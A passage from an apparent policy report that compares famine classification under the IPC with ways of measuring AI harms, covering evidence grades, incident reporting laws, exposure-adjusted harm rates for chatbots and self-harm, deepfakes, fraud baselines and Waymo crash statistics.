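| 2. Medium | One piece at R2, or two at R1 | Five pieces |
| 3. High | Two pieces at R2 | Six pieces |

At least two of the other pieces of evidence must come from the current season. At level 1, analysts may colour the district on the map but may not publish a population table, because the data can't support the numbers. For a projection, analysts need four to six further pieces of evidence and must write out their assumptions about future trends. The evidence on current conditions must be no more than 12 months old when the projection period ends.

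Classifying a famine has stricter requirements. To classify one "with solid evidence", analysts need direct R2 evidence on food, malnutrition and deaths, plus four other pieces of evidence. They may infer the food part if they have reliable data on malnutrition or deaths. Under the "reasonable evidence" label, they infer that one of the three thresholds has been met. They can also use weaker sources, such as hospital records of deaths, or arm measurements in place of weight for height. The IPC introduced this label in 2019 as "Famine Likely" and renamed it in 2022. PEER, a network of European environmental research centres, explained that it was for places where conditions prevent analysts from gathering enough evidence to declare a famine.

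Violence and floods had destroyed homes and cut off aid in Pibor county, South Sudan, and in 2020 reviewers concluded that famine was likely in four parts of the county. The IPC now includes Pibor among its confirmed famines. Both "famine" and "famine likely" call for immediate large-scale action, so a government can't cite the weaker label as a reason to wait. "Famine likely" also comes with an urgent request for more data.

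### Places analysts cannot enter

When war or disaster keeps surveyors out of an area altogether, the IPC accepts R0 evidence. Analysts need R0 evidence on at least two of food, malnutrition and deaths, or on all three if they are classifying a famine. They also need two pieces of more reliable evidence from the current season.

A team that arrives by helicopter may have only a few hours on the ground. The IPC suggests measuring arms, asking whether people have gone whole days without eating, interviewing health workers and counting graves. Analysts can also measure people who have just left the closed area, as long as they allow for the length of the journey. They need at least three sites to describe a district.

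Samples like these are biased in ways that are hard to correct. Children at a clinic are probably sicker than average, while families who fled may be stronger than those who stayed. The IPC warns against simply pooling data from homes with data from a food distribution point. It tells analysts to describe each sample separately and make a best estimate from what they know of the biases.

Under the looser rules, analysts may not publish a population table or update the projection later. The classification is valid only for a short time, and the map must mark the area as having reduced evidence. If the team worked without support from the IPC's central unit, outsiders must review the result.

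### Fewer interviews since 2025

Since the aid cuts of 2025, analysts have also lost evidence from places they can enter. The World Food Programme (WFP) supplies much of the IPC's data. Its interviews fell from 1.1 million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025, according to the *Global Report on Food Crises 2026*, an annual count by UN agencies and their partners. FAO's household interviews fell from about 170,000 to 118,000 over the same period.

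Some of the cuts are hard to see from outside. The Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought*, co-written by WFP's head of food security analysis, reports that WFP reduced its household survey rounds from two a year to one, shrank samples and stopped monitoring some areas that seemed less vulnerable. WFP still tracked prices in more than 2,000 markets, but its staff visited them a third less often. In Sudan, where there was famine, fewer than half of the child malnutrition surveys planned for 2025 took place. The WFP co-author has an obvious interest in more funding for surveys, but all of WFP's data collection costs only about $30 million a year.

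Under the IPC's scoring, reducing a district's sample from 150 households to 100 lowers the survey's score from R2 to R1+. Holding the year's only survey in the wrong season does the same. A district can therefore drop an evidence level, and perhaps lose its population table, without any change in how its people are eating.

Missing data can also be mistaken for improvement. The *Global Report on Food Crises 2026* counted 266 million people in high acute food insecurity in 2025. The total was lower than the year before mainly because the report covered fewer countries. Of the 65 countries and territories it selected, only 47 had usable data, the fewest in ten years. Five of the other 18 had data the year before, when they accounted for more than 27 million of the total. The gaps were partly due to a lack of funding, but some authorities also withheld permission to collect or share data.

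The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* estimates that 44 million of the 335 million people in crisis-affected areas in 2025, or about 13%, lived in countries without usable data. It also reports that FEWS NET's shutdown eliminated two of that year's three regular rounds. In March 2026, only two of 18 countries in West and Central Africa had new primary data to support their analysis.

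One measure shows a milder decline. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (2026) found that 68% of crisis data across 22 aid operations was available and up to date, down from 74%, and called the decrease marginal. But the measure covers only whether current data exist, so a survey that halved its sample would probably still count.

### Where evidence about AI comes from

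AI monitors have no regular survey to lose. They piece together evidence from journalists, courts, users, researchers and the developers themselves.

Most of the public databases rely on news reports, which are biased towards whatever editors find interesting. Lawsuits can reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages and records. But a complaint gives only one side's account, cases take years, and many end in a settlement that leaves the documents sealed.

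Users know what happened to them but often don't know why. A pensioner who sent money after hearing a grandson's voice on the phone can report the loss, but can't tell whether software produced the voice, let alone whose software it was. Researchers can test models, interview victims and study conversations that people agree to share, but how much they learn depends on what access they get.

Developers' logs are usually the richest source of evidence. OpenAI could estimate that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania because it had the conversations. It also chose what counted as a sign, how to detect it and when to publish, and nobody outside the company can repeat the count. Developers' logs also omit conversations with models that people download and run on their own computers.

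Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* concludes that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and neither industry nor government has committed to supplying data. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries in the study have reporting systems that go beyond independent databases.

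### Households and servers

For many AI harms, the companies being assessed hold the best evidence on their own servers. No single organisation owns the evidence of famine, so an analyst who doubts an official figure can, in principle, send surveyors to households, though governments and armed groups sometimes stop them.

The difference is smaller for some harms than for others. A survey can ask people whether they have lost money to a scam or found a fake sexual image of themselves, without any AI company's agreement. But surveys can't easily find rare harms. The IPC needs only 90 interviews because it is looking for conditions that affect a fifth of the population. For a harm that affects 1 person in 1,000, the same formula gives a sample of about 11,000 people, assuming simple random sampling and a margin of error of half that rate. At 1 in 10,000, it gives about 109,000. The upper phases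 of the illustrative scale for sexual deepfakes are set at rates this low, so a survey could show that a country was in Phase 2 but could not easily separate Phase 3 from Phase 4.

Surveys are also poor at identifying causes. Someone who became delusional while using a chatbot may not know which version they used or remember what it told them months earlier, but the developer may be able to look this up.

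### What developers must report

Wei and Heim found in July 2025 that only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed laws of their own. The table shows the main duties as of December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" in the Act; in the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish reports |
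| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely link to a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national authority where it happened, or the AI Office for providers it supervises | No duty to publish reports |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority able to act | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
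| New York, RAISE Act | A similar list of safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report by that office |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

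Article 73 is less clear. Its own starting date was 2 August 2026, but amendments in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, few systems seem clearly subject to the duty to report.

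The guidance was also late. Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance on the duty by 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still preparing it when it proposed the delays that November.

Some of the rules in Article 73 would suit an early warning system. A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause until it has told the authorities. This restriction matters more for AI than for most products, because a developer can change a chatbot for every user in an afternoon. National authorities must pass each report to the Commission immediately.

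The European Union's July amendments also put more of the evidence in one place. The AI Office alone now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Orrick notes that the office will receive the serious incident reports from those providers. It could eventually have the fullest collection of such reports anywhere, but it would have no duty to share them with anyone assessing a population.

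In China, providers must give users a way to report problems and must tell the government about illegal content, a rule that concerns a model's output more than the people it harms. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to monitor and handle safety incidents and to submit the results to the science ministry. Members of the US Congress have introduced bills on voluntary reporting, but no general federal duty to report appears to be in force.

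All the US and EU duties in the table are triggered by an event, so they miss ongoing problems such as slowly growing dependence on chatbots. None requires a developer to report each month how many people use a product or what share of them show signs of a given harm.

### Proposals for getting more evidence

Stronger mandatory reporting is the most direct remedy. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that before releasing a leading model, a developer should write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in it would count as an incident. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a programmer with no security training find and exploit a software flaw. If such a programmer then did so with the model's help, the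 developer would have 24 hours to tell a government agency, even if no one suffered a loss. The agency could then examine the model and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

This gives engineers a much clearer trigger than a phrase like "serious harm", and it catches near misses. But the developer writes the claims, so it has a reason to claim little. The proposal also covers only extreme threats to national security, and evidence of fraud or emotional dependence would rarely weaken such a case.

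Confidential sharing works on the opposite principle, that people say more when they don't expect punishment. The usual model is US aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes, including separate ones for pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. Wei and Heim argue that learning from incidents and holding companies responsible usually require different systems, because a company won't volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine it.

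AI developers already share some information. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its member firms had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This can help one company block an attack that another has already seen, but it does little for anyone trying to estimate how many people are suffering, because the information stays with the members.

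Reports from third parties would reduce dependence on developers. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation authorities. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Staff of the air traffic organisation supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had filed. Pesticide monitoring draws on an even wider group, including farm workers, doctors and poison control centres. For AI, the equivalents might be banks, schools, clinics and helplines. SB 53 requires California to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, though few people outside a developer would be able to notice one.

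Regular usage statistics would probably be more useful than any of these for classifying populations. A developer could publish monthly users by country and age group, and the share whose conversations meet an agreed definition of, for example, a mental health emergency. Reports of single incidents remain better for rare catastrophes, because a monthly average would arrive too late and give too little detail.

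Developers have reasons to be careful about sharing this evidence. Conversations contain medical and legal secrets, and removing the names may not be enough to hide who wrote them. Attackers can learn from a detailed account of a successful attack. Lawyers worry that a report to a regulator will end up as evidence in a lawsuit, and that rivals who exchange information may break competition law. Reporting can also be unfair, because a company that searches carefully for harm will report more of it than one that doesn't look.

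Most of these reasons weigh against releasing raw conversations, but much less against releasing a monthly count by country. The concern about fairness applies to counts too, but it is a reason to make every large developer use the same definition and let an auditor check the result.

### An illustrative evidence grade

An AI classification could carry an evidence grade much like the IPC's. In one illustrative scheme, which no organisation uses, analysts would check whether each source's method was sound, whether its data came from the current quarter, and whether anyone independent of the source could check the data. Evidence that passes all three tests would score A, evidence that fails one would score B, and everything else would score C. The age limit has to be tighter than for famine, where analysts can sometimes use a survey from six months ago, because most users of a chatbot may have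 moved to a different model in that time.

| Grade | Minimum direct evidence of harm | What analysts may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Low | One piece at B | A phase only |
| Medium | One piece at A, or two at B | A phase and population estimates |
| High | Two pieces at A, at least one from outside the companies concerned | A phase and population estimates |

In a classification of voice-cloning fraud among one country's pensioners, for example, a random survey from this quarter, with its data open to other researchers, scores A. The banks' audited loss figures score B because they are two quarters old. A voice-cloning company's own count of the accounts it closed for fraud is recent but impossible to check, so it also scores B, and it is evidence about the cause rather than a measure of harm. Thirty newspaper stories score C. The classification gets a medium grade, which the banks could raise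 to high by sending newer figures, without any AI company's cooperation.

The evidence on psychological harm from chatbots would score much worse. OpenAI's estimate, even if it were from this quarter, would score B at best, because outsiders can't check it. If it were the only direct evidence, analysts could publish a phase with a low grade and no population figures, even though the estimate itself includes one. Some readers would find that perverse, but it would give OpenAI a reason to let an auditor check the estimate, since the grade would then rise to medium.

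Analysts could treat a company that shares no data the way the IPC treats areas its analysts cannot enter. They would classify the harm using outside evidence, such as clinic records and interviews with former users, and note that they had no access to the company's data. Refusing to share data would then lower the evidence grade but not the severity phase.

Inferring harm from indirect evidence would be harder to do well for AI than for famine. When analysts infer deaths from hunger and malnutrition, they rely on decades of research into how these conditions lead to death. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how hours spent with a chatbot relate to hospital admissions, so many inferences would be little better than guesses. IPC maps have a separate category for areas with inadequate evidence, and early maps of AI harm would probably need it for most countries.

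## Counting harm against use

Famine analysts can state hunger as a rate because they know, at least roughly, how many people live in a district. They survey a sample of those people, and they know the district's usual level of hunger, called the baseline. Knowing this baseline kept the analysts in Tete from reading too much into one alarming survey result. War and flight can put the population figures badly out of date, but analysts can still estimate the share of a district's children who are malnourished.

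People who monitor AI harms can count incidents, but they seldom know how many people used the system, so they usually can't calculate a rate of harm. They also seldom know how common the harm was before the system existed.

### What a count mixes together

A rise in recorded incidents can have several causes, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to separate. People may be using AI more, each use may be causing more harm, or someone may be reporting the harm more readily. As a formula:

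*recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms reported*

Exposure is how much opportunity for harm there is, measured for example in users, conversations or miles driven. The harm rate is harm divided by exposure.

Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 of its 1 million users in one year and 1,500 of its 2 million users in the next. Total harm has risen by 50%, but because use has doubled, the harm rate has fallen by a quarter, from 1 to 0.75 per 1,000 users. If journalists have also become twice as likely to report a case, a database will show three times as many incidents as in the first year.

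An engineer would conclude from the rate per user that the product is getting safer, while a health minister would see 500 more victims in a population of about the same size. Famine analysts don't have to choose between the two measures, because everyone eats and the exposed population is therefore the whole population. A severity phase for AI harm would have to be based on harm per resident, as in famine classification. Harm per use would then help explain why the phase had changed.

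The share of harms reported is the hardest of the three factors to estimate. A harm reaches a public database only if someone notices it, recognises AI as a cause, makes a record that survives and passes it to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definitions. If 80% of cases get through each of these six stages, about 26% reach the database. If 50% get through each stage, fewer than 2% do. The database counts for two equally common harms could therefore differ by a factor of almost 17.

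Sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker has a good chance of coming to public attention. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the problem.

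The habits of a few people also affect the counts. In spring 2026, 123 named contributors accounted for about 84% of all submissions to the AI Incident Database. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that a handful of submitters had each sent hundreds of reports, while most had sent one, and that the most active had worked with the database as editors. If one of them took an interest in deepfakes, the deepfake count could rise. Richards and colleagues conclude that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics, and they instead use the database to study how companies respond to incidents.

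Automated collection has a different weakness, which is double counting. The OECD monitor groups news stories within a rolling window of four days, so a death, the lawsuit months later and the eventual settlement can each become a new entry. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves report fewer than 2% of incidents. Companies' filings to US investors had named the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of those involving wider social harm, such as damage to the information people rely on.

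A bias that stays constant cancels out when an analyst compares one year with the next. If a database records 5% of cases in both years, its count will still rise in proportion to the true number. This is the main reason Mengesha and colleagues estimate trends and say little about levels. But press interest in AI has not stayed constant since 2022, so the bias probably cancels only in part.

### From a question to a class

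The method of Mengesha and colleagues starts with a precisely worded *monitoring question*, which has four parts. Their main example concerns chatbots and self-harm:

- **Subject:** conversations between US users and chatbots;
- **Opportunity:** the user is seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm;
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them;
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year.

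The opportunity defines what counts as exposure, and the risk event defines what counts as harm. An analyst who changes either one, by asking only about teenagers or about deaths instead of bad replies, could get a different trend from the same period. There is also too little evidence to answer very narrow questions. Mengesha and colleagues suggest rewording the question if a search of the incident databases finds many cases that nearly fit but few that fit fully.

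The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence. At tier 1, a single authoritative source gives the number, as crash filings do for self-driving cars. At tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources, such as a census and a survey of how many people have received scam calls. At tier 3, experts give a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, or if the experts cannot agree, the question goes to tier 4, where the analyst declines to estimate. Incident databases normally supply only a minimum, since true harm cannot be lower than recorded harm. The confidence in the whole result is limited to the confidence in its weakest estimate.

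Finally, the analyst compares the two trends.

| Class | Exposure | Harm rate | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent attention to causes, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Close monitoring, in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue with current measures |
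| Unclassifiable | Either trend unknown or too uncertain | | Better data |

The classes describe only direction. A harm that affects ten people and one that affects ten million can both be Escalating, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that a Concentrating harm at a high level may need attention sooner than an Escalating one at a low level. An IPC phase instead gives the level, and the projection gives the direction. The method also compares only two totals, so a harm that surged in March and had ended by June could look like steady growth or decline over the year.

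### Chatbots and self-harm

No source records how many conversations about self-harm people have with chatbots, so Mengesha and colleagues built a tier 2 estimate, mostly from OpenAI's figures. They worked in steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, the share of them in the US (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. From these they estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
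2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this share throughout gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, which is the exposure.
3. OpenAI had also published how often its models gave undesired responses in difficult conversations of this kind. The estimate puts this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying gave about 2.4 million harmful or inadequate responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

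Exposure therefore tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7. Dividing 1.7 by 3 gives roughly 0.55, so the harm rate fell by almost half. The paper prints this division upside down, but its result is right. The classification is Mitigating, with medium confidence, even though the number of bad responses rose by 1.6 million that year.

The incident databases would have given a very different impression. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents in 2024 and twelve in 2025, and a language model estimated that these involved two cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of that increase came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on its users and one about harmful chatbot characters. Matches in the OECD monitor rose from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

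Mengesha and colleagues express the uncertainty in each estimate as a factor. A factor of 2 means they are 95% sure the true value lies between half the estimate and double it. They used 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, so their range for harm in 2025 is 2 to 8 million. A computer then draws random values from these ranges many times and classifies each draw. The reported weights are 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

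With these inputs, the harm rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The method subtracts the second figure from the first, counts only the difference, about 69%, towards the four named classes, and puts the rest under Unclassifiable. This deliberate penalty for conflicting draws is a reasonable kind of caution, but it means that 58.6% is not the chance that the harm rate fell. A reader would probably understand the 82% more easily.

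A bigger problem is that the calculation draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure. If the number of conversations is half the estimate, harm is half too, and the rate stays the same. The rate is just the assumed share of bad responses, 60% in 2024 and about 33% over 2025. Whether it fell depends almost entirely on OpenAI's grading of its own models and on whether other chatbots improved too.

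The second of these can be tested roughly. If ChatGPT had 60% of the conversations late in 2025 and no other chatbot improved, the overall rate would have fallen to about 44% instead of 33%, and Mitigating would still be the right class. The absolute numbers are less certain, because OpenAI measured responses in *challenging* conversations, and the share of bad responses in all conversations on the subject is probably lower. The average can also improve while things get worse for one group. Most of the publicised deaths involved teenagers, many of whom use companion chatbots designed to agree with them, and OpenAI's figures don't cover those products.

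### Methods from disease surveillance

Public health agencies have long worked with late, patchy reports that rise and fall with public attention. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried these agencies' methods on AI incidents in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The two projects come from the same programme at Arcadia Impact and share some authors, so they are not independent.

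Abraham and colleagues describe one reason for caution. Early in 2026, a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". People wanted a statement about the overall situation, and they got one from an informal post about news reports.

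The model takes four inputs: dated incidents from the AI Incident Database, a measure of exposure, the usual delay between an event and its report, and Google searches as a measure of public attention. It then makes three corrections.

The first correction is for reporting delay. Reports of self-driving incidents appeared an average of 170 days after the event, so the counts for recent months are too low at first. If a database usually holds 60% of a month's incidents by a certain point and has 12 at that point, the corrected count is 20. The second correction divides the number of incidents by how much the technology is used. For self-driving cars, the researchers used the miles that companies report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Nobody counts deepfakes, so the researchers used the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on the software site GitHub,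 with each bookmark losing half its weight every 24 months.

The third correction, applied only to deepfakes, estimates how much of the rise and fall in incidents follows worldwide searches for "deepfake" and removes that part. But people also search for deepfakes because deepfakes are doing more harm, so the correction can remove some of that harm from the count.

The researchers use the corrected series to infer which of six phases a harm is in: No Evidenced Occurrence, Rare Occurrence, Rapid Expansion and Unmitigated, Endemic and Unmitigated, Endemic and Mitigated, or Rare and Mitigated. These phases describe how a problem develops over time, as with an epidemic, and have little in common with IPC phases. The rules compare each month with the average for the same series, so a harm that had been terrible from the start would look normal.

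California offers an unusual chance to test such a model because companies testing self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues applied the phase rules separately to these reports and to the AI Incident Database. The resulting phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months compared, although collisions occurred throughout.

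This was a hard test for the model because there were only 75 incidents in more than ten years, too few to fill six phases, and because a journalist's idea of a notable crash differs from California's legal definition of a collision. The model might do better on a topic with more incidents. Still, this is the only case where the researchers could check it against mandatory reports, and it failed. Adjusting for miles driven also changed the apparent trend between December 2020 and November 2024. The raw count of incidents was flat, while incidents per million miles seemed to decline, though the decline was not statistically significant.

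Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should decide the phase, with the model as one input. To show that this could work, they read the self-driving incident reports and picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival on California's roads by 2022 and its withdrawal after a crash in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, and they assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, which is close to assuming the answer. As they acknowledge, they identified changes in how much the cars drove, not how dangerous they were. Nobody has yet given the reports to a panel that doesn't know the outcome.

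For deepfakes, the model detected a sharp change in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts rose sharply, and a raised level in all 43 months since. These results held when the researchers varied the settings. The label is less secure because it rests partly on the researchers' judgement, not only on the data. The six-phase rules gave Endemic and *Mitigated*, but the researchers chose Endemic and *Unmitigated* because they knew of no measure that had reduced the problem at a structural level. Their choice may well be the better one.

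### A single rate for frontier AI

A well-known measure of road safety is deaths per mile driven. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, looked for an equivalent for the most advanced AI systems. They combined four measures of incidents into one index: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, safety actions disclosed by OpenAI, and safety actions disclosed by Anthropic. A second index combined measures of use, including active users, messages, the volume of text processed and business spending.

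Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350%, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by more than 80%. The researchers recalculated the ratio leaving out each data source and each pair of sources in turn, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions.

This makes it very likely that use grew faster than recorded incidents. It is weaker evidence that AI became safer, because in all 45 versions it is unclear what should count as an incident. A banned account may be a harm that the company prevented, and a company that searches harder will find more accounts to ban. A lawsuit may never succeed. Business spending, which counts double in the usage index, grew 25-fold, while entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled. The database's volunteers and editors may not have kept up with new incidents.

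The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller fall. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's safety actions grew by a factor of 5.1 and messages to ChatGPT by 5.8, so actions per message fell by about an eighth. Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and call the result directional. The lead author has an interest in such a figure because he or she works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company also has reason to want it accurate.

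### Crashes per mile

Self-driving cars are the clearest example of well-measured exposure. Waymo's *Safety Impact* gives the company's own figures for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
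| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Although three is a small count, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

The human column took more work to compile than the Waymo column. Waymo must report to the federal government any contact that causes damage, and in 41% of its reported collisions both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers often report nothing, and by federal estimates police never hear of 60–70% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Waymo therefore leaves minor bumps out of its main comparison and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported cases. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and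 the reduction about 74%. The adjustment uses a national estimate, which may not fit every city.

The choice of place matters even more. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo operates, and 1.95 in its area of Phoenix. Waymo weights the human figures by where its own cars drive, but it cannot yet weight them by time of day because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

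Even the choice of unit can reverse a result. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, while Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. This works out to 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would look worse than human drivers by the first figure and better by the second. The second comparison is the fair one because a fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles.

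Other evidence supports this. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites a 2026 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims are a useful second measure because they do not depend on police reports.

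Most of this concerns one company, since few operators publish their mileage. To get mileage for the whole US industry, Mengesha and colleagues had to combine an industry association's totals with Waymo's announcements. They estimated that reported incidents fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while miles more than tripled, and gave Mitigating a weight of 91%. These rates include the trivial bumps, so they aren't comparable with the 3.77 for human drivers.

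Jang compared the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage data. One technique uses rear-end collisions. How often a car gets hit from behind depends mainly on how much it is on the road, so the number of these hits can stand in for mileage. For every 100 times a self-driving car was hit from behind in a fairly serious crash, it ran into the car in front about 12 times. For human-driven cars, the two numbers are equal. The technique would fail if self-driving cars braked so abruptly that other cars hit them more often, but Jang found no sign of this in the data.

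Jang also found that the federal records are easy to misread. Of the driverless cars that crashed, 52% were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. This accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in how often human and driverless crashes cause injury. That part of the gap is a real benefit to the public, but it doesn't come from better driving. Operators also describe driverless cars differently on the form, so a search for the most obvious code would return 455 Waymo crashes and only one from all other operators. The data on self-driving cars are among the best for any AI harm, but researchers still have to read them carefully.

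### Harms with a record from before AI

AI monitors have some baselines because police, health authorities and insurers were counting some of the relevant harms long before anyone blamed AI for them, as the table shows.

| Harm | Record from before AI | Exposure to AI | Main obstacle to attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of driverless cars | Police reports and miles driven | Miles, for a few operators | Small, since a car either has a human driver or doesn't |
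| Investment fraud | Complaints and reported losses | Number of attempts unknown | Victims often can't tell whether AI was involved |
| Suicide | Death registers | Rough estimates from company data | Many causes, and people in distress may seek out chatbots |
| Data breaches | Yearly industry counts | Number of attacks unknown | Attackers now use AI so widely that few cases are left to compare |
| Wrongful arrest after a face-recognition match | A few documented cases | Most police searches uncounted | The suspect may never learn of the match |
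| Sexual deepfakes | No regular count | Unknown | Small, since AI made the image |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | None | Held by companies | No agreed measure |

Knowing that AI caused a harm is different from having a baseline for it. Sexual deepfakes are clearly made with AI, but there is no good data series on faked sexual images from 2015 to compare them with. Fraud has a baseline, but AI's role in it is unclear.

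The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and the reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints (6%) mentioned AI, but 85% concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. AI's share of the complaints could therefore be almost anywhere between 6% and 85%.

The total depends on victims' willingness to complain. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a public authority or a consumer body. If that share had risen to 7.3%, it would explain the whole increase in complaints even if fraud had not increased. They also could not count attempted scams, so they left the question Unclassifiable, although they suspected that attempts were growing faster than losses.

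The paper assigned no class to AI-enabled breaches at large financial firms or to wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 in one year to 50 in a later year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by about 40%. The fall probably came from a change in who supplied the data. For wrongful arrests, the paper found only a handful of documented cases a year and no count of the face-recognition searches that most US police forces run. Of the paper's five questions, only the ones on chatbots and self-driving cars produced a class.

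Suicide has a better baseline than fraud because most wealthy countries register nearly every death, but an effect from chatbots could still be too small to detect in the national total. If a country had 50,000 suicides a year, and the number normally changed by about 1,000 from one year to the next, the total would not reveal 500 additional deaths to which chatbots had contributed. Chatbots might also have prevented some deaths by persuading people to seek help, and the register would show only the net effect.

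If people who discuss suicide with a chatbot die at a higher rate than non-users, the chatbot isn't necessarily the cause, because they may have been at higher risk before they used it. Researchers would need to know how similar people fared without a chatbot. A staggered release would help, because researchers could compare regions that got a product in January with regions that got it in June, but companies often launch everywhere at once.

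Self-driving cars avoid most of these problems because people still drive trillions of miles a year on the same kinds of road. Few other AI products will have such a comparison group for long. Once nearly everyone uses a chatbot, the people who don't will be unusual in other ways. For harms with no earlier record, such as emotional dependence, the first good survey will have to serve as the baseline, even though many respondents will already have used chatbots for years.

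## Consensus groups and independent review

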